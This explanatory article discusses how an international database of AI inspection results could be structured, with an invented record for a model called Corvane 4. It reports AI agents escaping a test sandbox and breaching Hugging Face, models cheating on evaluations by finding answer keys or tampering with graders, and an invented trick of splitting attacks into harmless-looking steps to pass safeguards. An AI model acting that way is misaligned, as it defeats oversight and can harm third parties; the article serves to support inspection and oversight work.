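# An international database of AI inspection results: contents, access and confidentiality

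## AI inspections and what a shared database would be for

An international database of AI inspection results would collect in one place what independent inspectors find when they examine frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), the companies that develop them and the data centres that run them. No such database appears to exist as of late November 2026. Other fields have comparable databases. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps the results of its checks on nuclear material, and port authorities share what their inspectors find aboard ships.

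Interest in outside checks on AI grew sharply during 2026. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents, programs that act with little human supervision, had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon admitted to intrusions by their own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission appealed for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Such a body would need somewhere to keep its inspectors' results, a term that can mean several different things.

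### From declaration to conclusion

An invented case helps to separate them. A developer is about to release a model, and its government worries that criminals could use the model to break into computer networks. The government's testing institute asks to examine it first, and the developer agrees. Under an international agreement, also invented, a model may complete no more than 10 of 40 simulated break-ins when its safeguards (the filters and refusals that block harmful requests) are switched off.

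| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | What a developer or state says about itself, before anyone has checked it | The developer writes that its model gives attackers no significant help |
| Inspection | An examination of an AI developer, model or data centre by someone independent of it, with a right of access that a rule or an agreement grants | Institute staff test the model, read the developer's test logs and interview its security team |
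| Evaluation | A test of what a model can do or how it behaves; one possible part of an inspection | The 40 simulated break-ins |
| Finding | What inspectors observed or measured | The model completes 12 of the 40 with safeguards off and 3 with safeguards on |
| Conclusion | The judgement that inspectors draw from findings | The model does not comply |
| Audit | A check, usually by a private body, of whether a developer's practices and claims meet a stated standard | An audit firm confirms that the developer ran every cyber test its own policy requires |
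| Incident report | An account of something that went wrong, usually from the organisation where it happened | Two months after release, the developer reports that a customer used the model to break into a hospital |

The difference between a finding and a conclusion matters most for a database. If the limit had applied to the model with its safeguards on, the same numbers would have supported the opposite judgement. If testers later learn that the 40 tasks were too easy, they can reassess the results of 12 and 3, but they could not do so if the database recorded only "does not comply".

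Real examiners have already disagreed in this way. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on its own risks, including the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, then read a private version of the report and other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A database entry that recorded only "risk low" would omit the possible threshold crossing, which might be what a government most wants to read about.

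Other sources use these terms differently. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or its developer, and "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Their "audit" combines the two and requires deep access to non-public information. They wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist by that standard. Most outside testers at the time had the same access as ordinary users, so most of their work was evaluation rather than inspection.

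### Who examines frontier models, and who sees the results

National AI institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, rely largely on developers' consent. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release under voluntary agreements, and Brundage and colleagues credit the two with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Their budgets do not reflect how many models each country produces. The American centre has $15 million a year and the British institute nearly $90 million, according to the article *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China has no single specialised body. Several agencies share oversight, and many of the best technical experts work in private research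 institutes that cannot require a company to open its most advanced models.

An institute's results go first to the developer, which largely decides how much to share with others. It may summarise them in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its behaviour and risks. In its response to a Future of Life Institute questionnaire, *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports the findings of the US and UK institutes and of private testers "where possible and relevant". Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside testers only in general terms, leave out the methods, or do not name the testers. A foreign government that reads such a card gets only the information available to the public.

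Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, so it does not have to rely on their consent alone. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through programming interfaces or to source code, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Article 78 obliges officials to protect trade secrets, so the full result of such an evaluation would stay mainly with the Commission and the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to disclose how they manage risk and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. It also reports that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

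Private auditors and testers depend on the developer for access and sometimes for money. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors that the companies select. This overlooks the government institutes, but companies do select the testers for most private work. The contracts are usually confidential too, so an outsider often cannot tell what a tester asked to see and did not get. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give the unredacted report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

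Timing also limits these tests. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before release, and so could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a testing organisation, was seeking a place inside the companies when it wrote this. Its argument does not depend on that interest, because a test of the finished model cannot observe what an unfinished one did inside the company.

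Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let inspectors in during September 2026. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) describes the offer from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei: desks, access badges, and the right to publish key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access". This counts as inspection because an agreement grants the access, even though the company being inspected picks the inspectors and negotiates the terms.

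Anthropic's inspection arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, began on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the withheld text. Other evaluators have less favourable terms; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, needs approval before it publishes anything.

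OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four partners: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months, and its agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice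 of partners but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

Inspectors can have generous access and still be unable to share much of what they find. In a separate project that began before the embedding scheme, METR studied how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It could share its top-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible,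 and both would be stronger for a database that many governments could open.

### What comes nearest to a shared database

The closest thing to an international collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. It draws on news reports. One of its entries, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security*, groups escapes by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot. An AI system wrote the summary and, based on the press article's description, the explanation of why the events count as an "incident". Tags record the industry, the kind of harm and the people affected. According to a notice, the contents should not be treated as the official view of the OECD or its members.

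That makes the monitor useful for counting and comparing events that reached the newspapers. In the invented case, it would record the break-in at the hospital if a journalist wrote about it, but not the 12 successes in 40 from two months earlier.

The OECD also runs a reporting framework named after the G7's Hiroshima process, which the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* discusses. Developers submit those reports about themselves, so they are declarations. System cards are mostly declarations too, though they include some outside findings. The national institutes have had an international network since 2024. Its ten members include Japan, Kenya and the European Union but not China. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network completed guidance in July 2026 on how to evaluate models, not a pool of results.

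The initiatives since October have not changed this. On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot in which countries would agree on categories of incident and then work out how to exchange reports securely. In November six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a "Paris call" under which the companies will permit some independent testing. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is not yet clear how the signatories would enforce the call.

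### Three purposes

A shared database could help states check that an agreement is kept, help developers and testers learn from failures, or let one country rely on another's inspection. A record is one entry that covers one inspection of one identified object. The invented model shows how differently each use would shape a record.

States that want to check compliance need little technical detail, but they need to trust it. Their record would identify the model precisely enough that the developer could not swap it for a less capable one. It would state the limit of 10, the finding of 12 and the conclusion, and it would note anything the developer refused to show. The readers are the parties to the agreement and the secretariat, the permanent staff who would run the database. They do not need to know which software flaws the model exploited, and the host state, where the developer is based,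 would have good reason to keep those details from its rivals.

A database meant for learning needs details that a compliance record can leave out. If the model's 3 successes with safeguards enabled all came from one trick, in which the tester split the attack into steps that each looked harmless, other developers could try it on their own models the same week. They would want to know how the trick worked and what fixed it, but would not need the company's name. Wong compared this with aviation, where airlines and authorities study near misses so that others can avoid them. The comparison is imperfect because a description of a working trick also helps attackers until every exposed developer has fixed the weakness. These records would therefore go first to security staff at developers and testing bodies, with wider publication later, if at all.

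Relying on another country's inspection requires the most detail about how it was done. A second country that wants to admit the model to its market without repeating 40 tests must know which version the institute examined, what tools and how much time the model had, whether the safeguards were on, and who did the testing. It must also know when to stop relying on the result. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems, and they want findings to state the conditions under which they hold. If the developer updated the model three weeks after the inspection, the 12 in 40 result is for an earlier version. Regulators and institutes abroad would use the database this way, and the network's guidance matters to them because a shared result is of little use to a country that distrusts the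 test behind it.

These uses can also interfere with one another. A developer that expects a sanction for every bad finding has reason to show inspectors less, which leaves less to learn from. A record without the company's name, meanwhile, is useless for enforcement. One database could still serve all three uses if it had access tiers, with each class of reader seeing only certain parts of a record. But inspectors would first have to collect enough information for the most demanding use.

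## What a record would contain

To serve all three purposes, a record would need six layers: the identity of the inspected object, the declarations about it, an account of the inspection, the findings, the conclusion and any corrective action. Published proposals describe parts of such a record, mostly the declarations, and the division below combines those parts as an illustration. In the table, "sensitivity" means the harm that could result if the wrong person read an entry.

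| Layer | Main contents | Which purpose needs it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, exact model version or data centre, host state | Compliance and reliance on another country's inspection; learning needs only the type of model | Low for a released model, higher for an unannounced one or for a data centre's address |
| Declarations | Chips and their location, computing power used, training data and code, model weights | Mainly compliance | Moderate for chips, very high for data, code and weights |
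| Inspection | Who examined the object, when, with what access and which tests; what the developer refused | Mainly reliance; compliance needs the refusals, learning needs the method | Mostly low, but high for the test tasks |
| Findings | Measurements, test conditions, how a safeguard failed | All three, in different detail | Low for a total score, high for a working method of attack |
| Conclusion | The rule, the judgement, how long it holds | Compliance and reliance | Little technical risk, but possible commercial and political damage |
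| Corrective action | What the developer must change, by when, and the result of any retest | All three | High until the fix is in place |

### Identity of the model or data centre

Because developers change models without renaming them, a record would give a version number and a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list ensuring that the right model is tested as one of the main difficulties when one country evaluates another's AI. They suggest running the test in a sealed area of a chip, where both sides can confirm that the code and weights are the ones the developer trained or deployed, but doubt that the chips available in 2024 were secure enough for this to work against a well-resourced state.

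This layer is harmless for a released model, but an entry for an unannounced one would reveal to rivals that it exists and roughly when to expect it. The address of a data centre is sensitive because an enemy could use it to choose military targets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, acknowledge that risk but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

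### Declarations, from public facts to model weights

How much a database could collect depends on who has to agree to supply it. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses in nuclear safeguards, its checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Krawec judged each tool by its technical difficulty, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it and how soon it could start. The paper discusses three of them in detail:

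- **A database of public information** would gather news, research papers, patents, company announcements and shipping data on hardware, with tags for the country, company, model and equipment. Krawec rates it highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without asking any government or developer.
- **Voluntary reporting** would extend what developers already publish in system cards. They might add summaries of the computing power they used, known cases of misuse, or the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The rating is medium, since it depends on the companies' goodwill.
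- **Confidential hardware inventories** would list everything in a data centre, from chips and memory to network equipment and cooling. Krawec rates these low, because they require a central body with the power to demand them.

An inspector would generally gain less from the sources with better ratings. Public information costs little to collect, but a state that wanted to hide a data centre would keep it out of the news. Krawec recommends comparing public information, company disclosures and independent checks. To allow this, a record would have to keep them in separate fields and name the source of each.

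Scher and Thiergart are much more optimistic about hardware. They rate a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible and achievable in under a year. Operators would report their chips, and inspectors would check the unique identifiers of a random sample. The disagreement is mostly about politics, because Scher and Thiergart assume governments have already decided to cooperate, whereas Krawec asks what could happen without a new international body. Scher and Thiergart still expect a difficult start, because millions of AI chips are already in use and they knew of no central record of where those chips are.

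*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a registry that would track each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Every chip would carry a unique number, and producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible, which would give every company in the supply chain a reason to check its customers. Auditors could check chips at random rather than count them all, because a frontier training run needs so many that random checks would probably reveal a diversion. Belfield thought the registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. None of them is from mainland China, because Belfield designed the scheme for the United States and its allies. A database with wider membership would have to include Chinese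 chipmakers.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with the most detailed list of hardware fields. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and they acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist. Under Article V, each state would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to submit a register of its chip clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them, and their serial numbers where available. States would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead.

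The draft measures computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100 chip and covers any cluster with more capacity than 16 of them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to register. The threshold follows from the treaty's limits on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. States would have to report training runs above 10²² FLOP in advance and ban those above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the higher one.

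A registry of chips does not show how anyone uses them. Baker and colleagues therefore separate declarations about owning large clusters from declarations about using them. Declarations of use would include model weights, training code, and the data used in training and everyday operation. These declarations are far more sensitive than a list of hardware, because a competitor who obtained the weights would have the product itself.

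Declarations of use also have to be nearly complete. In both pairs of proposals on verification, inspectors add up the declared work and check that too little chip time remains for a forbidden training run. A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 H100s would provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If its operator accounted for 20 million, the missing 1.6 million would be enough, at half the chips' maximum speed, for a training run of about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is nearly three times the size at which the draft treaty's ban begins. To rule out a forbidden run, the operator would have to account for more than 97% of the chips' time.

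The database would not need to hold the weights or the code. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to check such material with technology that reveals only a small amount of information, such as a judgement on compliance. The draft treaty would require a state to report all its training code and data before a large training run, but inspectors could review them on site and could not take data away. For these declarations, the record would need only a description of the material, its fingerprint and a note of who checked it.

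### The account of the inspection

A foreign regulator deciding whether to trust a result would read this layer first, looking for the inspectors' names or institution, the dates, any payments from the developer, and the kinds of access the inspectors had. Brundage and colleagues mention model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews as things an auditor may need. The record should also list the requests that were refused, because otherwise a reader couldn't tell whether the inspectors were refused or never asked.

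Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, as a shorthand for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. AAL-1 corresponds to best practice in early 2026. AAL-2, the near-term goal for leading developers, requires more non-public information and an assessment of the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible yet.

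The level would be useful in a record, but it could not replace the details. Two AAL-1 examinations might differ in whether the testers could switch off the model's safeguards. For the hypothetical model in the previous section, that is the difference between 12 successful break-ins and 3.

Most of this layer could circulate fairly widely. The test tasks are the exception, because a developer who has them can train a model to pass the test. A record could name the set of tasks and its version while the testing institute kept the tasks confidential.

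Inspectors also have to decide what to leave out. Article X of the draft treaty provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, limited to 20 a year in any one state. Inspectors would report only what is relevant to the treaty. But the same article requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, including inspection results. Article XIII bars states from gaining access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The draft does not specify which rule would apply to a copy of a model that the technical body had obtained for monitoring. Inspectors would be safest assuming that both governments will read whatever goes into the record.

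### Why a score needs its test conditions

In June 2026 METR, an evaluator that now has staff inside Anthropic, published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimate depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, with difficulty measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. METR gives the model many tasks with known or estimated human times and records how often it succeeds. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. One way to write the curve is:

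P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. When t equals h, P is one half, so a horizon of 71 hours means that the model has a 50% chance of success on a task that takes a person 71 hours. The model itself may finish much faster.

A model cheats when it gets credit without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answer key or tampering with the program that marks its work. If a model attempts 20 tasks of the same length, solves 8, fails 6 and cheats on the other 6, its success rate depends on how the testers treat cheating. The rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (8 out of 14) if they discard those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. This choice can change the horizon much more than it changes the success rate. With a gently falling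 curve (β = 0.4), the horizon implied by 70% is about 23 times the one implied by 40%.

Cheating can reasonably be counted in more than one way. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do honest software work should count it as failure, but someone worried about what the model could achieve by any means might prefer to count it as success, at least if the trick would also work outside the test. METR described its June figures as not robust, and users of a database that stored only one of them would not see why.

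To make such a result comparable with others, a record would need at least these fields:

- the exact model version and its settings, including how long it may reason before answering
- whether the safeguards were on or off
- the set of tasks, its version, and the longest human time in it, since a horizon far beyond the longest task is an extrapolation
- how the testers obtained the human times
- the tools and supporting software the model had, and its limits on time and computing cost
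- the number of tasks and of attempts at each
- what counted as success, who checked it, and separate counts of honest successes, failures and cheated runs
- the method of calculation and the margin of error

The separate counts are probably the most valuable entry, because a reader who disagreed with how METR treated cheating could use them, along with the results for each task, to recalculate the horizon without repeating the test.

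### Conclusion and corrective action

The conclusion should appear with the exact wording of the rule that the inspectors applied. Inspectors should also be able to record conclusions other than "complies" and "does not comply". Baker and colleagues suggest that when evidence is ambiguous, inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate further, use more intrusive checks or demand a temporary pause. All of these take time, and in the meantime the accurate entry would be "unresolved".

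Every conclusion also needs an expiry condition, which Brundage and colleagues want to take effect automatically. The trigger for a model could be a change to its weights or safeguards, or a date by which someone must test it again.

If a developer rents its computing power, the record also has to show who was responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues propose treating a failure to meet the duty to report as evidence. A cloud company or host government will often notice a violation before an international inspector does, so its silence may suggest that it was involved. To support that inference, the record would need to include who first reported the violation and when. Silence is weaker evidence against a cloud company that has promised not to look at its customers' data.

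Corrective action might mean retraining a model, adding a filter, restricting who can use the model or halting its development. Each action needs its own deadline and retest. Once the fix is in place, other developers may learn the most from this layer.

### An invented record

The record below continues the case from the previous section. Everything in it is invented, including the developer Corvane, its model Corvane 4 and the host state Arden.

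| Layer | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Record number | 2028-0042 |
| | Object | Corvane 4, version 4.0.2, before release; fingerprint of the weights attached |
| | Developer and host state | Corvane, Arden |
| Declarations | Hardware for training | 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site for 88 days |
| | Computing power for training | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| | Data, code and weights | Remain with the developer; the record holds fingerprints only |
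| | Developer's claim about risk | The model gives attackers no significant help |
| Inspection | Inspectors | Six staff of Arden's national AI institute; no payment from Corvane |
| | Dates | 6 to 17 March 2028 |
| | Access | Model with safeguards on and off, Corvane's test logs, interviews with four members of its security team |
| | Refused | Logs of how Corvane's own staff use the model |
| | Assurance level | AAL-1 |
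| | Test | 40 simulated break-ins; one attempt at each per safeguard setting; eight-hour limit; standard hacking tools; no internet access |
| Findings | Safeguards off | 12 of 40 completed; in 2 of the 12, the model used a password from a file that testers had left on the machine by mistake |
| | Safeguards on | 3 of 40 completed, all by splitting the attack into steps that each looked harmless |
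| Conclusion | Rule | No more than 10 of 40 with safeguards off |
| | Judgement | Does not comply |
| | Developer's comment | Corvane disputes the 2 successes that used the password file |
| | Valid until | Any change to the weights or safeguards, or 17 September 2028 |
| Corrective action | Splitting trick | Corvane must add a filter by 24 March; retest pending |
| | Excess over the limit | Corvane must submit a retrained model by 30 June; retest pending |
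| | Interim restriction | From 27 March, Arden allows release to approved business customers only, with safeguards on |
| | Linked incident reports | None |

Inspectors can already check the declared figures for hardware and computing power against each other. At 40% of their maximum speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 88 days, so the two figures are consistent. This does not prove that either is true, but a mismatch would have given inspectors a reason to ask questions.

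The conclusion depends on two runs. The inspectors counted the password file as a legitimate find because real companies also leave passwords exposed. Corvane can argue that the file was a mistake in the test and that finding it was no evidence of the model's skill. Without those two successes, the score is 10 and the model complies. If the inspectors dropped the two tasks, the score would be 10 of 38, for which the agreement sets no limit. Its drafters should have settled this beforehand, but another government can at least see from the record how narrow the judgement was.

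The score also depends partly on chance. If the 40 tasks are a random sample of possible break-ins, 12 successes are consistent with a true success rate between about 18% and 45% (the usual 95% interval). The limit of 10 in 40, or 25%, is well inside that range. More tasks would narrow the range. The parties could also agree to treat the score on the day as final, as in an exam, but they would have to accept that a similar set of tasks might produce the opposite judgement.

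The two corrective actions solve different problems. A filter against the splitting trick might reduce the 3 successes to none, but it cannot affect the 12 successes with the safeguards off, which are the ones the limit applies to. Only a change to the model itself could reduce those. If the record had a single box for "corrective action completed", Corvane could tick it after adding the filter and still be in breach.

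The record would fit on two pages. Arden's institute would keep the 40 tasks, the full transcripts of the 80 runs and the exact wording that got past the safeguards. The record would need a reference number for each transcript so that an authorised reviewer could look up the two disputed runs and see how the model found the password.

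## How findings would be submitted, checked and corrected

Corvane's record would enter the database five weeks after the inspection ended. The record is invented, as are the steps and dates below.

| Date in 2028 | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 March | The inspection ends; Arden's institute sends Corvane and the secretariat a one-page notice with the raw scores |
| 31 March | The institute sends Corvane a draft report |
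| 14 April | Deadline for Corvane's comments |
| 20 April | Two reviewers from other countries' institutes finish their check |
| 21 April | The secretariat enters the record |
| 28 April | Corvane releases an updated model, version 4.1 |

### From draft to entry

The notice on the last day fixes the scores of 12 and 3 before anyone has time to argue about them. Otherwise the inspectors could soften the draft because they want Corvane to invite them back, or because Arden's government wants its leading AI company to pass. An institute that examined a rival country's model might be tempted to make the draft harsher. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which studied nine American industries, suggests a similar two-stage approach for severe AI incidents, with a short report soon after discovery and the details later. The notice also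 lets Corvane start work on the filter a week before the draft is ready, which helps because the filter must be added by 24 March.

Corvane then has two weeks to point out errors, ask the institute to remove secrets and add a dissent, but it cannot change a finding. The inspectors answer each point in writing, which is how the dispute about the password file enters the record. Corvane gains nothing by stalling, because the process continues without its comments if it does not reply. It could still call an embarrassing detail a trade secret, so someone else would have to decide on disputed redactions. The record should show where text is missing and why.

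Vague rules give a company more room to argue at this stage. When the American road safety regulator did not specify which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers. According to Wei and Heim, one of them later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

The reviewers check the model's fingerprint, read transcripts of the test runs and decide whether the conclusion follows from the rule. They should read a random sample of the 65 failed runs as well as the 15 successful ones. If they read only the successful runs, they would miss any successes wrongly recorded as failures, so they could lower Corvane's score but never raise it. A reviewer from a country with its own frontier developer could use the transcripts to learn about Corvane's model, or keep raising objections until the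 record is out of date. Arden could limit these risks by letting reviewers read transcripts only at its institute and setting a deadline for the review.

Staff shortages may be a more common problem than bad faith. The EU unit that enforces the AI Act against frontier developers started with 36 people, according to The Next Web.

At entry, the secretariat checks that the record is complete, then signs and dates it. The secretariat may not edit the content, and the institute keeps a signed copy that would expose any tampering. If Corvane and the inspectors still disagree, the record is entered and marked "disputed", so that a developer or its host state can't keep a bad result out of the database by continuing to object.

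### Correcting an entry

Suppose that in May the institute finds a marking error in one of the 12 break-ins, but not one of the two that used the password file. The score would drop to 11, still over the limit of 10. If Corvane then won its argument about the password file, the score would drop to 9 and the model would comply.

The secretariat should add each correction to the record without deleting the earlier version, and include the date, the reason and the name of whoever approved it. It should also notify every regulator that has opened the record, since one of them may have kept the model off its market because of the original score. Corvane could try to challenge one success after another until only 10 remain, so a challenge should reopen all 80 runs, including those the model failed.

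### What the inspectors examined

Corvane releases version 4.1 when the record is a week old. Whether each finding still applies depends on what it is about. The 12 break-ins with safeguards off are a finding about the weights when used with a particular set of tools. The 3 with safeguards on are a finding about the whole product, including Corvane's filters. The security team's statements to inspectors are about the company, and a count of chips would be about the site, so neither depends on the model's version.

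The fingerprint shows only whether the weights are identical. Even slight retraining changes it, although the model may behave almost exactly as before. A model with unchanged weights can also become much more capable if its developer gives it internet access or more time to work. A record therefore has to specify whether each finding covers the weights, the product, the company or the site.

California's SB 53 has a similar difficulty. Large developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If a developer were allowed to compare each update only with the previous one, it could split a large change into ten small ones, none of them substantial. A database could prevent this by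 comparing every update with the version that inspectors examined.

### When a finding lapses

Corvane's record is valid until its model's weights or safeguards change in any way. That rule is too crude. The filter that Corvane must add by 24 March changes the safeguards, so the record would lapse four weeks before it entered the database. A developer could also get rid of any bad conclusion by retraining its model for an hour.

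A better rule would look at what the change does to the reasoning behind the conclusion. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, wants developers to write down a structured argument that their model does not endanger national security. They would then have to report, within 24 hours of discovery, any event that weakens a claim in that argument. Applied to inspections, this means that a finding lapses when a change weakens the claim it supports. Five rules follow:

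- After retraining, measurements of the old weights no longer apply to the new version.
- After the developer adds tools or allows more time, a finding that the model can do something still applies, but a finding that it cannot do something lapses.
- After a change to the safeguards, only the results with safeguards on lapse.
- Findings about a company or site lapse on a fixed date, or earlier if the company or site changes in a relevant way.
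- A conclusion of "does not comply" stands until a retest, whatever the developer changes.

A lapsed finding stays in the database as a historical record, but readers can no longer apply it to the current model. The table shows how the rules would apply to three alternative versions of the 4.1 update, released six weeks after the inspection.

| Change in version 4.1 | 12 of 40, safeguards off | 3 of 40, safeguards on | "Does not comply" |
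|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger filter | Still applies | Lapses | Stands |
| Internet access | Applies as a minimum | Applies as a minimum | Stands |
| Further training on programming | Lapses | Lapses | Stands until a retest |

The third case is the most awkward, because the judgement stands although no measurement of the current model supports it. Corvane has to ask for a retest, which seems right for a model that has just failed a test. But a slow or hostile institute could keep a repaired model off the market. The institute should have a deadline for the retest, perhaps 30 days, after which the entry changes to "unresolved".

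If Corvane 4 had instead passed, completing only 8 of the 40 break-ins, its favourable conclusion would no longer apply after further training, and Corvane would need a new inspection after every such update. That would be expensive and would give the company a reason to hide updates. To avoid this, the institute could rerun a random selection of the 32 tasks that the model had failed, and repeat the whole test if it now completed any of them.

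This works best for models far below the limit. A model that scored 8 would exceed the limit with only 3 new successes. A check of 10 tasks would include at least one of those 3 about 69% of the time, and a check of 20 would do so about 96% of the time. A model that scored 2 would need 9 new successes to exceed the limit, and a check of 10 tasks would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. These figures assume that a model gets the same result each time it repeats a task, but real models often don't.

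### Missing records and the Hugging Face breach

A search might return nothing because nobody inspected the model, the developer turned inspectors away, or the institute never submitted its report. The secretariat could tell these cases apart if institutes had to request a record number before each inspection. Corvane's record number would exist by 6 March, and the entry would show "overdue" if no draft followed.

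Incidents are harder to track because nobody announces them in advance. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became public because Hugging Face noticed it. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part days later, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED reports that the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during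 training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

A threshold based on injury excludes most of the events that developers could learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. AI incidents may not follow the same pattern, but the breach shows that a failure can be serious without meeting such a threshold.

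Exemptions can be just as damaging. Some American states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, and companies kept quiet even when the thieves had taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, according to research that Wei and Heim describe.

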